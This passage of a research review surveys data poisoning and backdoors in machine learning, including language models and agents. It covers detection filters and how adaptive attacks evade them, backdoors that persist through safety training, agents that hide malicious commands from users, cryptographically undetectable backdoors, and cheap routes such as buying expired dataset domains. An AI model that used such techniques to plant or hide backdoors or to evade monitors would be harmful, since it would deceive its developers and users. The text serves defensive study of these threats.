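They prove that, on some problems, no weighting guarantees convergence if the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and shifts the data consistently in one direction, even if each shift is limited in size. The learner cannot distinguish the shift from a genuine change in the tasks, so a weighting that suppressed one would suppress the other. Poison that averages out to zero has the same effect if its permitted size grows at least as fast as T.

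The learner can withstand two weaker kinds of attacker. If the poison averages out to zero and stays limited, the learner still converges, though a clever attacker can slow it down. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number K of tasks, the learner can reject updates that look anomalous. Hu and Duan show that, for linear models, the remaining error is then at most of order K²/T, where T is the number of tasks. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the learner needs four times as many tasks for the same guarantee.

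The dividing line resembles the one Gao and colleagues found for a single training set, where a learner can withstand a shrinking share of poison but not always a constant one. Hu and Duan's impossibility result covers only learners that restrain their updates in this way, so it describes a weakness of that method. Another common approach is to store some old examples and mix them into each new task. In Hu and Duan's experiments, this resisted occasional large attacks better than a standard method that restrains updates, because the stored clean examples counteracted the poison. Under frequent small attacks, it did significantly worse.

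### Data sets and groups that are harder to poison

Results also vary for reasons unrelated to the training recipe. When Suya and colleagues ran indiscriminate attacks with 3 percent poison, the damage depended on how far apart the classes were, how much the examples within each class varied, and how freely the attacker could choose the poisoned examples.

To measure these properties, they project the data onto the direction that the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. They then calculate two ratios by dividing the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes, and separately by the range of values that a poisoned example may take. For distinguishing the digits 6 and 9, the ratios are 6.9 and 0.24, and poisoning raised the error of a support vector machine by 2.7 percentage points. For a collection of emails, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.01, and the error rose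 by 32 points.

A classifier's accuracy on clean data doesn't reliably predict this kind of vulnerability. On census data, the classifier predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 had an error of 21.5 percent before poisoning, and poison added only 3.2 percentage points. When Suya and colleagues removed the borderline emails from the email collection, the error without poison fell to 0.2 percent, but poison still added 33 percentage points.

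Their upper limit on the damage shows why the attacker's freedom matters. For a support vector machine, the error after the best possible attack is at most

clean loss + ε · (1 + R),

where the loss is the smooth measure of error that the classifier minimises, ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data and R is the range of values open to a poisoned example. With 3 percent poison and a range of 4, the attacker can add at most 0.15 to the clean loss. With a range of 40, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. These data sets differ in many other ways, so the match between the ratios and the damage is a correlation, although a test in which the researchers varied one property at a time pointed the same way.

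A developer can change these properties by changing the features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate trucks from ships, using features from several image networks, some only partly trained. Better features separated the classes more clearly and reduced the damage from poisoning, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the rise in error. This is compatible with the finding that frozen extractors made targeted attacks easier, because the attackers have different aims. Well-separated features make it hard to move the whole boundary, but an attacker with one target only needs poisoned images whose features lie next to that target's.

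An attacker can also target a group, such as divorced people in one occupation, rather than a single example or the whole population. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article, reports how many poisoned examples it takes to make a linear classifier misclassify at least half of a chosen group. In artificial data with two classes, almost every group was easy to attack when the labels were noisy or the classes overlapped. This is consistent with the theorems on unavoidable error, which show that noisy labels increase the error an attacker can force.

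When the classes were well separated and the clean classifier was accurate, the difficulty of poisoning a group varied widely within a data set. A group at the edge of its class needed few poisoned examples, because the boundary could move past it while misclassifying few others. One group in the middle of its class needed more than 800, because the boundary could not reach it without misclassifying many of its neighbours, whose correct labels counteracted the poison.

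The difficulty of the attack also varied widely in the census data. Among people who earned $50,000 or less, the clean classifier made no errors on either divorced craft and repair workers or people who had never married. An attacker needed 281 poisoned examples for the first group and 1,490 for the second. In the artificial data, group size did not clearly predict the difficulty. The best predictor was how much worse the classifier had to fit the clean data to get the group wrong.

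This protection depends on the learner as well as the data. A model with a straight decision boundary cannot misclassify a small group in the middle of a class without also misclassifying some of its neighbours, but a large neural network can. That may be one reason the larger network in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* lost about twice as much accuracy on its worst-hit groups as the smaller one.

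## Whether poison can be detected in the data or in the trained model

A developer who could pick out the poisoned examples before training, or recognise a poisoned model afterwards, could keep using a vulnerable learning method. The developer can search the whole training set, but usually has no description of what unpoisoned data should look like.

### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without such a description nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet's training set and kept the correct labels. This made the trained classifier more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it contained a hat. A model could learn the same association from a dataset in which some cats happened to wear hats.

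Natural image features can act like backdoor triggers even without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on the ordinary ImageNet data label the photograph "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label an image "deer".

In the spam example, the hundred marked emails labelled "not spam" could come from an attacker, or from a newsletter service that puts the mark in all its mail. If the two training sets are identical, any detector that uses only the data classifies both the same way and is wrong about one. Detectors can still work against poison that looks less natural, but each relies on an assumption about the poison or the honest data. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions in existing defences.

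| Assumption | Resulting defence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples are outliers in the network's internal features | Delete examples whose features stand apart | Poison designed to have features like those of clean examples |
| The trigger is small or has a known form | Search for triggers of that form | Larger triggers that look natural, such as the hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Delete examples that do not help | Correctly labelled poison, which can help |
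| Patterns shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Partition voting | Tasks where rare patterns matter, on which accuracy falls |

### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is

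s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the model rarely gives the attacker's label without poison and nearly always gives it with all the poison. If 100 poisoned emails raise the probability of that label from 2 to 98 percent, each adds almost one percentage point on average.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they train 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the model on every other one. Poisoned examples help each other a lot, so the method searches for the group whose members help each other most. An exact search is too slow, so they run an approximate one many times and delete the 10 percent of examples that turn up most often. They prove that the group whose members help each other most is exactly the set of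 poisoned examples if the estimates are accurate and the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by a large enough margin.

They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with poison fractions from 1.5 to 10 percent. Without a defence, the networks classified between 11 and 76 percent of triggered images correctly. After the deletions they classified 83 to 85 percent correctly, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better on six of the attacks. But on an attack with 10 percent poison, all correctly labelled, it reached only 71 percent, compared with 85 percent for the new method.

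The assumption failed in one of the eight cases because the training set contained so much poison that even half of the data was enough for the backdoor to work fully. Adding another poisoned image therefore made no difference, and the measured strength was zero. Training on 30 percent of the data solved the problem. But the researchers knew which images were poisoned when they diagnosed the failure. A developer wouldn't know this and would have to try several subset sizes.

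Rare genuine cases pose a more basic difficulty. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each additional photograph of it improves accuracy on that breed a lot. Their method deletes strong features whether or not an attacker put them there. They defend this by pointing out that a natural feature stronger than the backdoor would make an even better trigger. But a developer may still need the model to recognise the rare breed, so filtering the data can bring back the trade-off between resisting poison and learning rare cases.

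### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, filtering out a backdoor and learning robustly are nearly the same problem. Under those conditions, a developer is unlikely to avoid the difficulty of detecting poison by finding a learner that tolerates it. They define a classifier's robust error as the share of inputs that some permitted trigger could make it misclassify. A filter succeeds if minimising the robust error on the remaining training data gives a low robust error on new inputs.

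A developer with a good filter can get a robust learner by filtering the data and then training on what remains. The theorem covers poison fractions up to a third. The filter has to keep nearly all the clean examples, but it can leave some poison in as long as a function with low robust error still fits the remaining data.

Developers can also use a robust learner to filter poison out of a training set. A robust spam filter classifies marked spam as spam, so its output differs from the false labels in the training set, and the developer can delete the emails where the two differ. The theorem requires a learner that withstands twice as much poison as the training set contains, so filtering a set with 5 percent poison takes a learner that withstands 10 percent. Manoj and Blum attribute this factor of two to their analysis.

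These results require the learner to know the full set of permitted triggers, none of which may change an input's correct label. Some function in the class must also classify the honest data perfectly. Under these conditions, a developer who minimises the robust error on enough data either gets a robust classifier or finds that the error stays high, which reveals the poison. In a test on handwritten digits, the robust training error rose with the poison fraction, but minimising this error may take too much computation for large models.

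Under these conditions, a learner that withstands backdoors at least indirectly contains a filter for poisoned data, even if it never marks any example as suspicious. Designing a new kind of learner therefore does not avoid the problem of distinguishing poisoned data from honest data.

### Poison that a network learns early

Several detectors for image classifiers rely on the assumption that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. This is plausible for a backdoor, because the poisoned images share a trigger, while clean images of cats, for example, vary a lot.

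In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) use this to train a network that learns the backdoor and little else. Their method, HARVEY, first trains a network normally and selects the half of the training set that the network fits best, which contains most of the poison. It then trains a new network on that half, makes it unlearn the rest, and repeats the selection over 20 rounds. The final network gives a high probability to the labels of poisoned images and a low one to those of most clean images. HARVEY sets aside every example whose label gets a probability above one half, then uses the network from the first round to recover clean images set aside by mistake.

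On CIFAR-10 with 10 percent poison, the HARVEY defense reduced the success rate of all six attacks tested to below 2 percent. With the larger of two networks, it removed 99.7 percent of the poisoned images on average. About a third of the images it deleted were clean, but accuracy barely fell.

A year later, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) tested HARVEY against more attacks, at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. One attack still succeeded 75 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, and another succeeded 79 percent of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger data set.

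Their new method, ABCS, looks for a set of clean images to train on, without trying to separate all the clean images from all the poisoned ones. It adds up the network's uncertainty about each image over 40 passes through the data, keeps the images with the highest totals, and trains a new network on them. The images it keeps make up a little over half of the training set. During selection, ABCS also slightly raises the network's uncertainty about images that are difficult for it, which widens the gap in uncertainty between those images and the poisoned ones.

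The table compares the two methods with ABL, an earlier method that isolates the images a network fits best and then makes the network unlearn them. The figures cover eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which succeeded at least 95 percent of the time without a defence.

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | at least 95% | up to 100% |
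| ABL | 88.6% | 25.6% | 62.4% |
| HARVEY | 93.7% | 15.3% | 75.4% |
| ABCS | 94.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% |

ABCS can discard so many images without losing accuracy because those images were easy for the network, and training on more of them would have improved it little. Against the most successful attack, ABCS left only about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images. The whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training.

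ABCS is as accurate as the unprotected learner on this task and resists all eight attacks. This is evidence that a learner can be accurate here without being vulnerable to artificial triggers. A certified defence would provide stronger evidence, since HARVEY also looked nearly perfect until its designers tried other attacks.

ABCS also keeps the difficult examples, which probably include rare genuine cases. It would therefore probably also keep poison that is difficult for a network, such as false labels on scattered members of a small group.

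The method would be hard to apply to the pre-training of language models. They usually process most of their text only about once, so there would be no series of passes over which to compare the model's uncertainty about each document. Poison can also be much rarer in pre-training data. One image in 20 was poisoned in these experiments, compared with roughly one token in 600,000 in Souly and colleagues' largest pre-training run.

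### A poison that survived every filter

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poison for fine-tuning data that makes a language model view a chosen person, country or religion favourably. The paper tests the poison against 11 data-level defences, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples. Some of the others relied on information that no real defender would have. In one, a language model judged every example after being told how the attack worked and its target. Another defence used a different model to paraphrase every answer in the data set.

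No filter based on word frequencies or a judge model removed more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples. Similar filters flagged 4 to 8 percent of clean examples, so the filters did little better than chance. These kinds of filter can detect some poison, since they caught every poisoned example in some older attacks.

The researchers measured success by how often the trained model named the target when asked about its favourites. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. Paraphrasing weakened the attack more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. For GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the models tested, it more than halved the success rate for three of the four targets, in one case from 78 to 24 percent, but the rate for the fourth rose from 36 to 52 percent.

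Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on actual examples of the poison for all four targets. Filtering with it stopped the attack completely for one target, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34 to 56 percent of the time. The classifier picked the correct category out of five about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This is weak evidence about any single example, but over 2,000 examples, accuracy would typically vary by only about one percentage point by chance. If the advantage held for every target, a similar classifier could detect that a data set was poisoned without being able to identify which examples to delete. It would still need training on samples of the poison.

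The attacker in these experiments had much more control than someone who slips a few documents into a corpus, because every example in the data set was poisoned in the main experiments. Success also depended on the fraction of examples that were poisoned rather than the number, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Clean data can dilute this poison because a general attitude, unlike a rare trigger, affects answers to ordinary questions, and clean examples also teach the model how to answer those.

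The researchers also made a version in which the attitude appeared only after a trigger. They poisoned half of its data set, and the attack again survived the judge model and the paraphrasing. The threat is therefore realistic for a developer who takes a whole fine-tuning set from an untrusted supplier. For such a developer, knowing where the data came from may be more useful than inspecting each example.

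### Watching what the model does

After training, a defender may want to detect whether the model has a backdoor, work out which inputs trigger it, or remove it. A defender can succeed at one of these tasks without succeeding at the others. For example, an auditor may notice that a model behaves oddly without finding the trigger, and a developer who retrains on filtered data may remove a backdoor without learning that it existed.

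Draganov and colleagues audited their poisoned models by asking them direct questions and having another model judge the answers. The judge flagged every test of the models that always showed the planted attitude as suspicious, but it also flagged 30 percent of the tests of a clean model. The audits worked much less well when the attitude needed a trigger. An automated tool that questions a model over several steps hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, with or without a trigger.

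Examining a model's internal behaviour may also fail to reveal poison if the auditor measures the wrong thing. Granziol showed that poison can change a prediction while barely affecting the curvature of the error.

A backdoor in an agent is easier to detect once the agent acts. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs, and tested it on the clean and poisoned conversations they had used to train the agents in *SilentCall*. A small classifier first rates how dangerous each command looks. If it rates a command critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. On about 10,000 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of the legitimate ones, compared with 16 percent for the classifier alone. The monitor added about half a second per command on average.

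The test used the same malicious command throughout, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor detects one command in many contexts. The monitor can work without the trigger or access to the model. It also does not rely on what the agent tells the user, and under standard settings the poisoned agents' replies never mentioned the malicious command.

Two other methods detected the backdoor before it did any harm. The first samples the model's responses with more randomness than usual, which can make the backdoor activate even when its hidden condition is not met. In one poisoned model, the added randomness raised the rate of malicious commands on requests that did not meet the condition from 0.3 percent to 1.3 percent. An attacker can make these unintended activations rarer, and additional reinforcement learning roughly halved them. The second method compares the model's weights with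 those of a clean model trained by the same recipe, which few users could do. Standard alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

### Recovering the attacker's rule

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature, and seeing thousands of valid signatures does not help anyone else forge another. If a trigger rule worked this way, a defender who had collected thousands of triggered inputs still could not predict which new inputs would set off the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that nobody can plant such a rule if it enters training only through the labels.

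Let V(x) be 1 if the input x should trigger the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker's training procedure takes a labelled sample S = (x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ)) and produces a model. Suppose this model fails to misbehave on a share ε₁ of triggers and misbehaves on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma concerns the classifier

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise.

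The lemma is that the procedure that produces h efficiently learns V, with an error rate of at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. This holds because the training procedure depends on V only through S, so anyone with a labelled sample can run it, and because h is wrong exactly when the backdoor fails. For example, if half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 5 percent of them and misfires on 2 percent of the rest, h is wrong 3.5 percent of the time.

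A defender with as many labelled observations as the attacker used can therefore recover the rule by repeating the attacker's training. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient attacker can plant it through labels. This holds even with a secret key. The defender can read a key that is part of the model's input, and the lemma applies to a key in the weights because it can only have got there through the labels.

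Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used two partly secret rules to determine which inputs were triggers. One rule checked whether the number at a secret position was large. The other combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, which makes the rule very hard to learn through ordinary training. For each rule, the defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker and trained the same base model to predict which inputs were triggers.

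With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the simple rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. For the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The attacker's models had correctly separated 82 to 87 percent of their training examples for the hard rule, so they had memorised examples without finding the rule.

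A second experiment used triggers that required up to ten chosen strings to appear together. The attacker and defender needed nearly the same number of examples however many strings the trigger required. A third experiment tested three published types of text backdoor, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The defender recovered them about as accurately as the attacker had planted them.

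### Where the observations come from

The practical weakness of this result is that the defender needs examples of triggers. A thousand emails containing a random string of 20 letters can easily teach a model a backdoor that responds to that string, but a defender who has only the finished model would have about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings to search. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to find, and suggests that defenders collect them through deliberate testing or after an attack is discovered.

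In one version of the second experiment, the defender had to find likely triggers by analysing the poisoned model. When a trigger required one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten strings most attempts failed. The search used the exact text that the backdoor made the model produce, which gave the defender a substantial advantage. A real defender may not know what the planted behaviour is.

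A defender who does know what to look for can also run the poisoned model on any input and see whether it misbehaves. This identifies triggers without any labelled observations, so Kaneko's positive result adds little for inputs the defender already has. The impossibility result is more informative because it rules out a class of trigger rules that an attacker might want to plant.

The lemma assumes that the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work. It does not cover attackers who use their secret rule to optimise the poisoned inputs. It also offers little protection against instance-targeted poisoning, where the only "trigger" is one unmodified input that the defender may not know about until the attack succeeds.

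### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that undetectable backdoors exist, but for attackers with more control over training. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company can build a digital-signature check into any model, which lets someone with the key get the decision they want by making a tiny change to any application. Someone without the key who can only query the original and altered models cannot efficiently find any input on which they differ.

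A second construction is undetectable even if the bank can inspect all the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random features. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and manipulates only the random numbers the algorithm uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one.

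*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to deep networks and to defenders with unlimited computing power. The result requires that the network start with a fixed random layer that compresses n input values into m numbers, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. No test can then distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor with an advantage greater than √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million values into 100, √(m/n) is 1 percent.

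This backdoor is a secret change that the trainer can make to any input with almost no effect on the network's output. Honestly trained networks of this type also have different inputs that give nearly the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer generates the first layer in a way that lets them know one such change. The backdoor is therefore private knowledge of a weakness that honestly trained networks also have, which helps explain why even an unlimited search of the weights cannot prove that anyone planted it.

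None of these constructions proves that data poisoning is undetectable, because the attacker changes the model directly or controls the random numbers, and someone who only contributes data can do neither. The constructions that withstand inspection of the weights use the same training data as honest training. A developer can rule out these attacks by running the training and generating the random numbers honestly, but poisoned examples would still be in the training set.

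Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition of undetectability. They base this on filters that look for statistical outliers, but this is weak support because later attacks have evaded such filters. Kaneko's lemma gives a stronger reason, but only for rules planted through labels. It does not cover poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised using a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way, but no one has proved it impossible.

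### Removing a backdoor after training

The methods that worked best in the image experiments went back to the data and trained a new model. ABL instead trains a model and then tries to repair it by unlearning the examples it flags as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell from 61 to 41 percent, and two of the seven attacks still succeeded more than three quarters of the time. Unlearning can only be as good as the selection of examples, and someone who downloads a finished model usually does not have the training data to select from.

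More people can do further training on clean data, but it is unreliable. It weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments only slowly, and it made Hu and colleagues' attack on command-line agents more effective. Pallakonda and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which language models kept their backdoors through safety training. A likely reason is that the clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not directly correct what the model does when the trigger appears.

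Further training on clean data can fail completely to remove a backdoor if the attacker controls the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent. This result does not apply to an attacker who can only poison the data.

A defender can also try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input before the model classifies it, so that a small trigger no longer determines the classification. The defender must know an upper limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to mask the larger trigger may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

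## How to judge a defence

The right test for a defence depends on the kind of weakness it is meant to remove. Changing the training recipe so that an attack fails may fully remove a weakness specific to that setup, but it is little evidence of whether every accurate learner is vulnerable.

### Tests for the four kinds of weakness

A fix for a setup-specific weakness changes only an incidental detail, so it should not reduce clean accuracy. It should also work with different network designs and random seeds. In the experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, attack success ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent across four runs that differed only in their seed, so a single run is weak evidence. If an attack fails in 25 trials out of 25, its true success rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it fails in 100 out of 100, the limit is 3 percent. Testers should also redesign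 the attack for the new setup. Training from scratch seemed to stop clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 until Geiping and colleagues designed one for networks trained that way.

To show that the weakness is specific to a method, the designer needs to produce a resistant learner that matches an ordinary one in clean accuracy and uses the same data, including any pretraining data. If the resistant learner is less accurate, testers should compare it with an ordinary learner whose accuracy has been lowered to the same level by simple means, such as stopping training early. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 90 to 80 percent and attack success from 95 to 40 percent. If stopping early gives the same two figures, the defence is no better than a shorter training run.

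If a weakness can be removed only by giving up some accuracy, results from one favourable setting are not enough to judge a defence. The designer should report clean accuracy and attack success at every strength of the defence and over a range of poison counts. Accuracy on rare groups should be reported separately, because an average hides it. If a group makes up 1 percent of inputs and the defence cuts accuracy on it from 80 to 30 percent, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. The designer should also give separate figures for the computation needed in training and in use. The sixteen small networks that vote in Wang and Feizi's defence, for example, were faster to train than one large network but much slower to run.

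Even if a weakness is unavoidable, a designer can measure how far a learner is from the best possible one. With a VC dimension of 10 and 0.1 percent poison, Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound on adversarial risk is 0.03 percent when a perfect classifier exists. A learner with a 3 percent risk on the worst-case task behind that bound might have a lot of room for improvement, though the bound may be too low for any learner to reach. Once a learner is close to the bound, a designer can reduce the risk on that task further only by changing what the attacker controls.

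### Filters that failed against better attacks

Outlier filters show why a defence needs an adaptive attack. Koh and colleagues tested five of them, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5 percent of every class before training:

- The L2 filter removes examples far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes.
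- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples that fit it worst.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions in which the data vary most and removes examples that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes examples that are far from their closest neighbours.

All five filters failed against an attack that poisoned 3 percent of the training data. Even with the filter that worked best against it, the spam classifier's error rose to 24 percent.

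Each filter looks for examples that stand out individually, but an attacker can plan all the poisoned examples together. A poisoned example that would look odd on its own looks normal to the nearest-neighbour filter if other poisoned examples surround it. The loss filter can also miss poisoned examples, because a model that has learned them has low loss on them.

The loss filter did much better against a weaker attack that was designed without regard to the filter, which raised the spam classifier's error to only 10 percent. The filter also did well when the attacker wrongly guessed which measure of error the defender's model minimised. A tester who gave the attacker too little information would therefore have overrated the filter.

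These attacks were indiscriminate and the models were linear, so the figures do not apply directly to targeted attacks on neural networks. But an attacker with a single target has to change the model much less, which should make the attack harder to detect.

Eight years later, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* found the same pattern in models that predict a number. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and kept the poisoned examples close to the clean ones. The tests covered three defences. TRIM repeatedly keeps the examples the model fits best, Huber regression limits the influence of large errors, and SEVER removes examples that pull the model in unusual directions.

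When the attack put most weight on staying hidden, most of these defences gave worse predictions than no defence at all on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. TRIM can do this by discarding genuine examples that fit badly and keeping the poisoned ones. In an artificial example, it began to miss poison when about 24 percent of the data was poisoned, even though it was given the number of poisoned examples. Most targeted attacks need far smaller fractions than these. Still, testers should always include an undefended model, because a defence can do harm.

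The same study proposes a replacement, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects examples that fall too far outside the expected range. It did better than most of the older defences when more than 20 to 30 percent of the data were poisoned. But the tests did not use an attack designed to evade BayesClean, so its results are no more reliable than those of the filters before 2018.

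### Certificates and test scores

The strongest attack tried so far gives a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do, while a certificate gives a proven upper limit. A defence that scores well in tests may do worse against a new attack, which would raise the lower limit. But no attack can do more damage than the upper limit, even if the attacker knows how the defence works, because the proof covers every change to the training data that the attacker is allowed to make.

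Outlier filters illustrate this. In 2017 the same three researchers calculated upper limits on the damage attacks could do despite the L2 and slab filters. The limits were low for two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, but the calculation could not rule out serious damage for spam and film reviews. When Koh and colleagues later developed stronger attacks, the spam and film review classifiers failed, while the two image classifiers held up much better.

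A certificate depends on assumptions, for example that nobody poisoned the pretraining data or that a trigger changes only a few pixels. The proof can also be wrong, as it was in the 2023 analysis of differentially private training.

The most common limitation of a certificate is the number of poisoned examples it covers. With sixteen models, a partition vote can guarantee an answer against at most eight changes. When Wang and Feizi poisoned 128 of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet64, a backdoor with a large trigger succeeded 83.5 percent of the time against this vote, compared with 95 percent against a single network. The certificate was valid but did not cover an attack of that size.

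A developer should estimate how many examples an attacker could plant, then check what share of predictions a defence's certificate protects against that many. The number can be large for data from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year.

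Since each replaced image counts as two changes, a partition vote would have to withstand about 80,000 changes. Even if all the models agreed, the vote would need about 160,000 models, each trained on about 2,500 images. That would be far too few for a model that is supposed to recognise almost anything.

An attacker may need to replace only a tiny fraction of the training images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset, or 0.00025 percent of the total, and left the captions unchanged. The trained model then gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60 percent of cases. One defence is to train many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote. To guarantee an answer against 1,000 replacements, it would need at least 4,000 models, each trained on at most about 100,000 images.

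### Limiting what the attacker can change

The attacker could buy this control because LAION-400M is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, without the images. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, and some of the domains have since expired and are for sale. Whoever buys a domain decides what later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues found this problem in all ten of the image collections they first examined, but they found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

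An attacker can also poison collections that copy content at a fixed time, by changing the content just before it is copied. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator reverses the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English articles this way, although limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

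Developers can guard both routes without changing the learner. For a list of image addresses, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The user then hashes each downloaded file and discards any whose code doesn't match. For Wikipedia, giving moderators a day to correct a snapshot before its release would raise the share of malicious edits they catch from about 50 to 90 percent.

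These measures work even if the learner's weakness is inherent, because every theorem about unavoidable error assumes that the attacker controls a certain amount of the data. With a VC dimension of 10, cutting the poison fraction from 0.1 to 0.01 percent lowers Hanneke and colleagues' upper bound on the best learner's risk from 42 to 4.2 percent, and the lower bound also falls tenfold. Both bounds fall even if the learner gets no better at telling planted examples from genuine ones.

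A developer should measure how much it costs an attacker to get each poisoned page accepted, as well as the share of bad pages that source checks reject. The rejection rate alone can be misleading if an attack needs a fixed number of documents. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. If an attacker can publish 1,000 pages and the checks reject 90 percent of them, 100 remain and this attack would probably fail. But if publishing 10,000 pages costs little more, 1,000 remain and the checks no longer help.

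Hashes take little computation, but rejecting every file that doesn't match its hash can remove a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues checked Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, against the original files. They found that 2.9 million of the images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it.

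A matching hash also proves only that the file is the same one the maintainer saw. It gives no protection if the file was already poisoned, and a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different websites. That makes poisoning harder, but it also excludes genuine information that only a few sites carry, so choosing data this way involves the same trade-off between resisting poison and learning rare facts.

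Some developers have a small set of trusted examples. An early spam defence trained one model on the trusted set alone and another on the trusted set plus a single new email, and rejected the email if the two models differed too much. Testing one email at a time could miss poisoned emails that do harm only in large numbers. In the 2026 regression experiments, a method that used a small trusted set did well on most of the data but poorly on house prices. Koh and colleagues considered it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without excluding unusual but genuine examples. A developer with a large enough trusted set could train on it alone.

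### What governments recommend

Official guidance has adopted much of this. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends hashing all raw data and keeping a signed record of where each item came from and who changed it. The record should be append-only, so that nobody can secretly rewrite it. The guidance also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check them properly.

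Some of the NSA's other advice fits the evidence less well. It recommends removing statistical outliers, the approach that failed in 2018. It also suggests adding clean data until the poisoned examples are outnumbered and the model "forgets" them. This may help against poison that lowers general accuracy, but Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor. The agency also treats an abrupt change in a system's inputs or performance as a likely sign of an attack, but targeted poisoning doesn't necessarily cause one.

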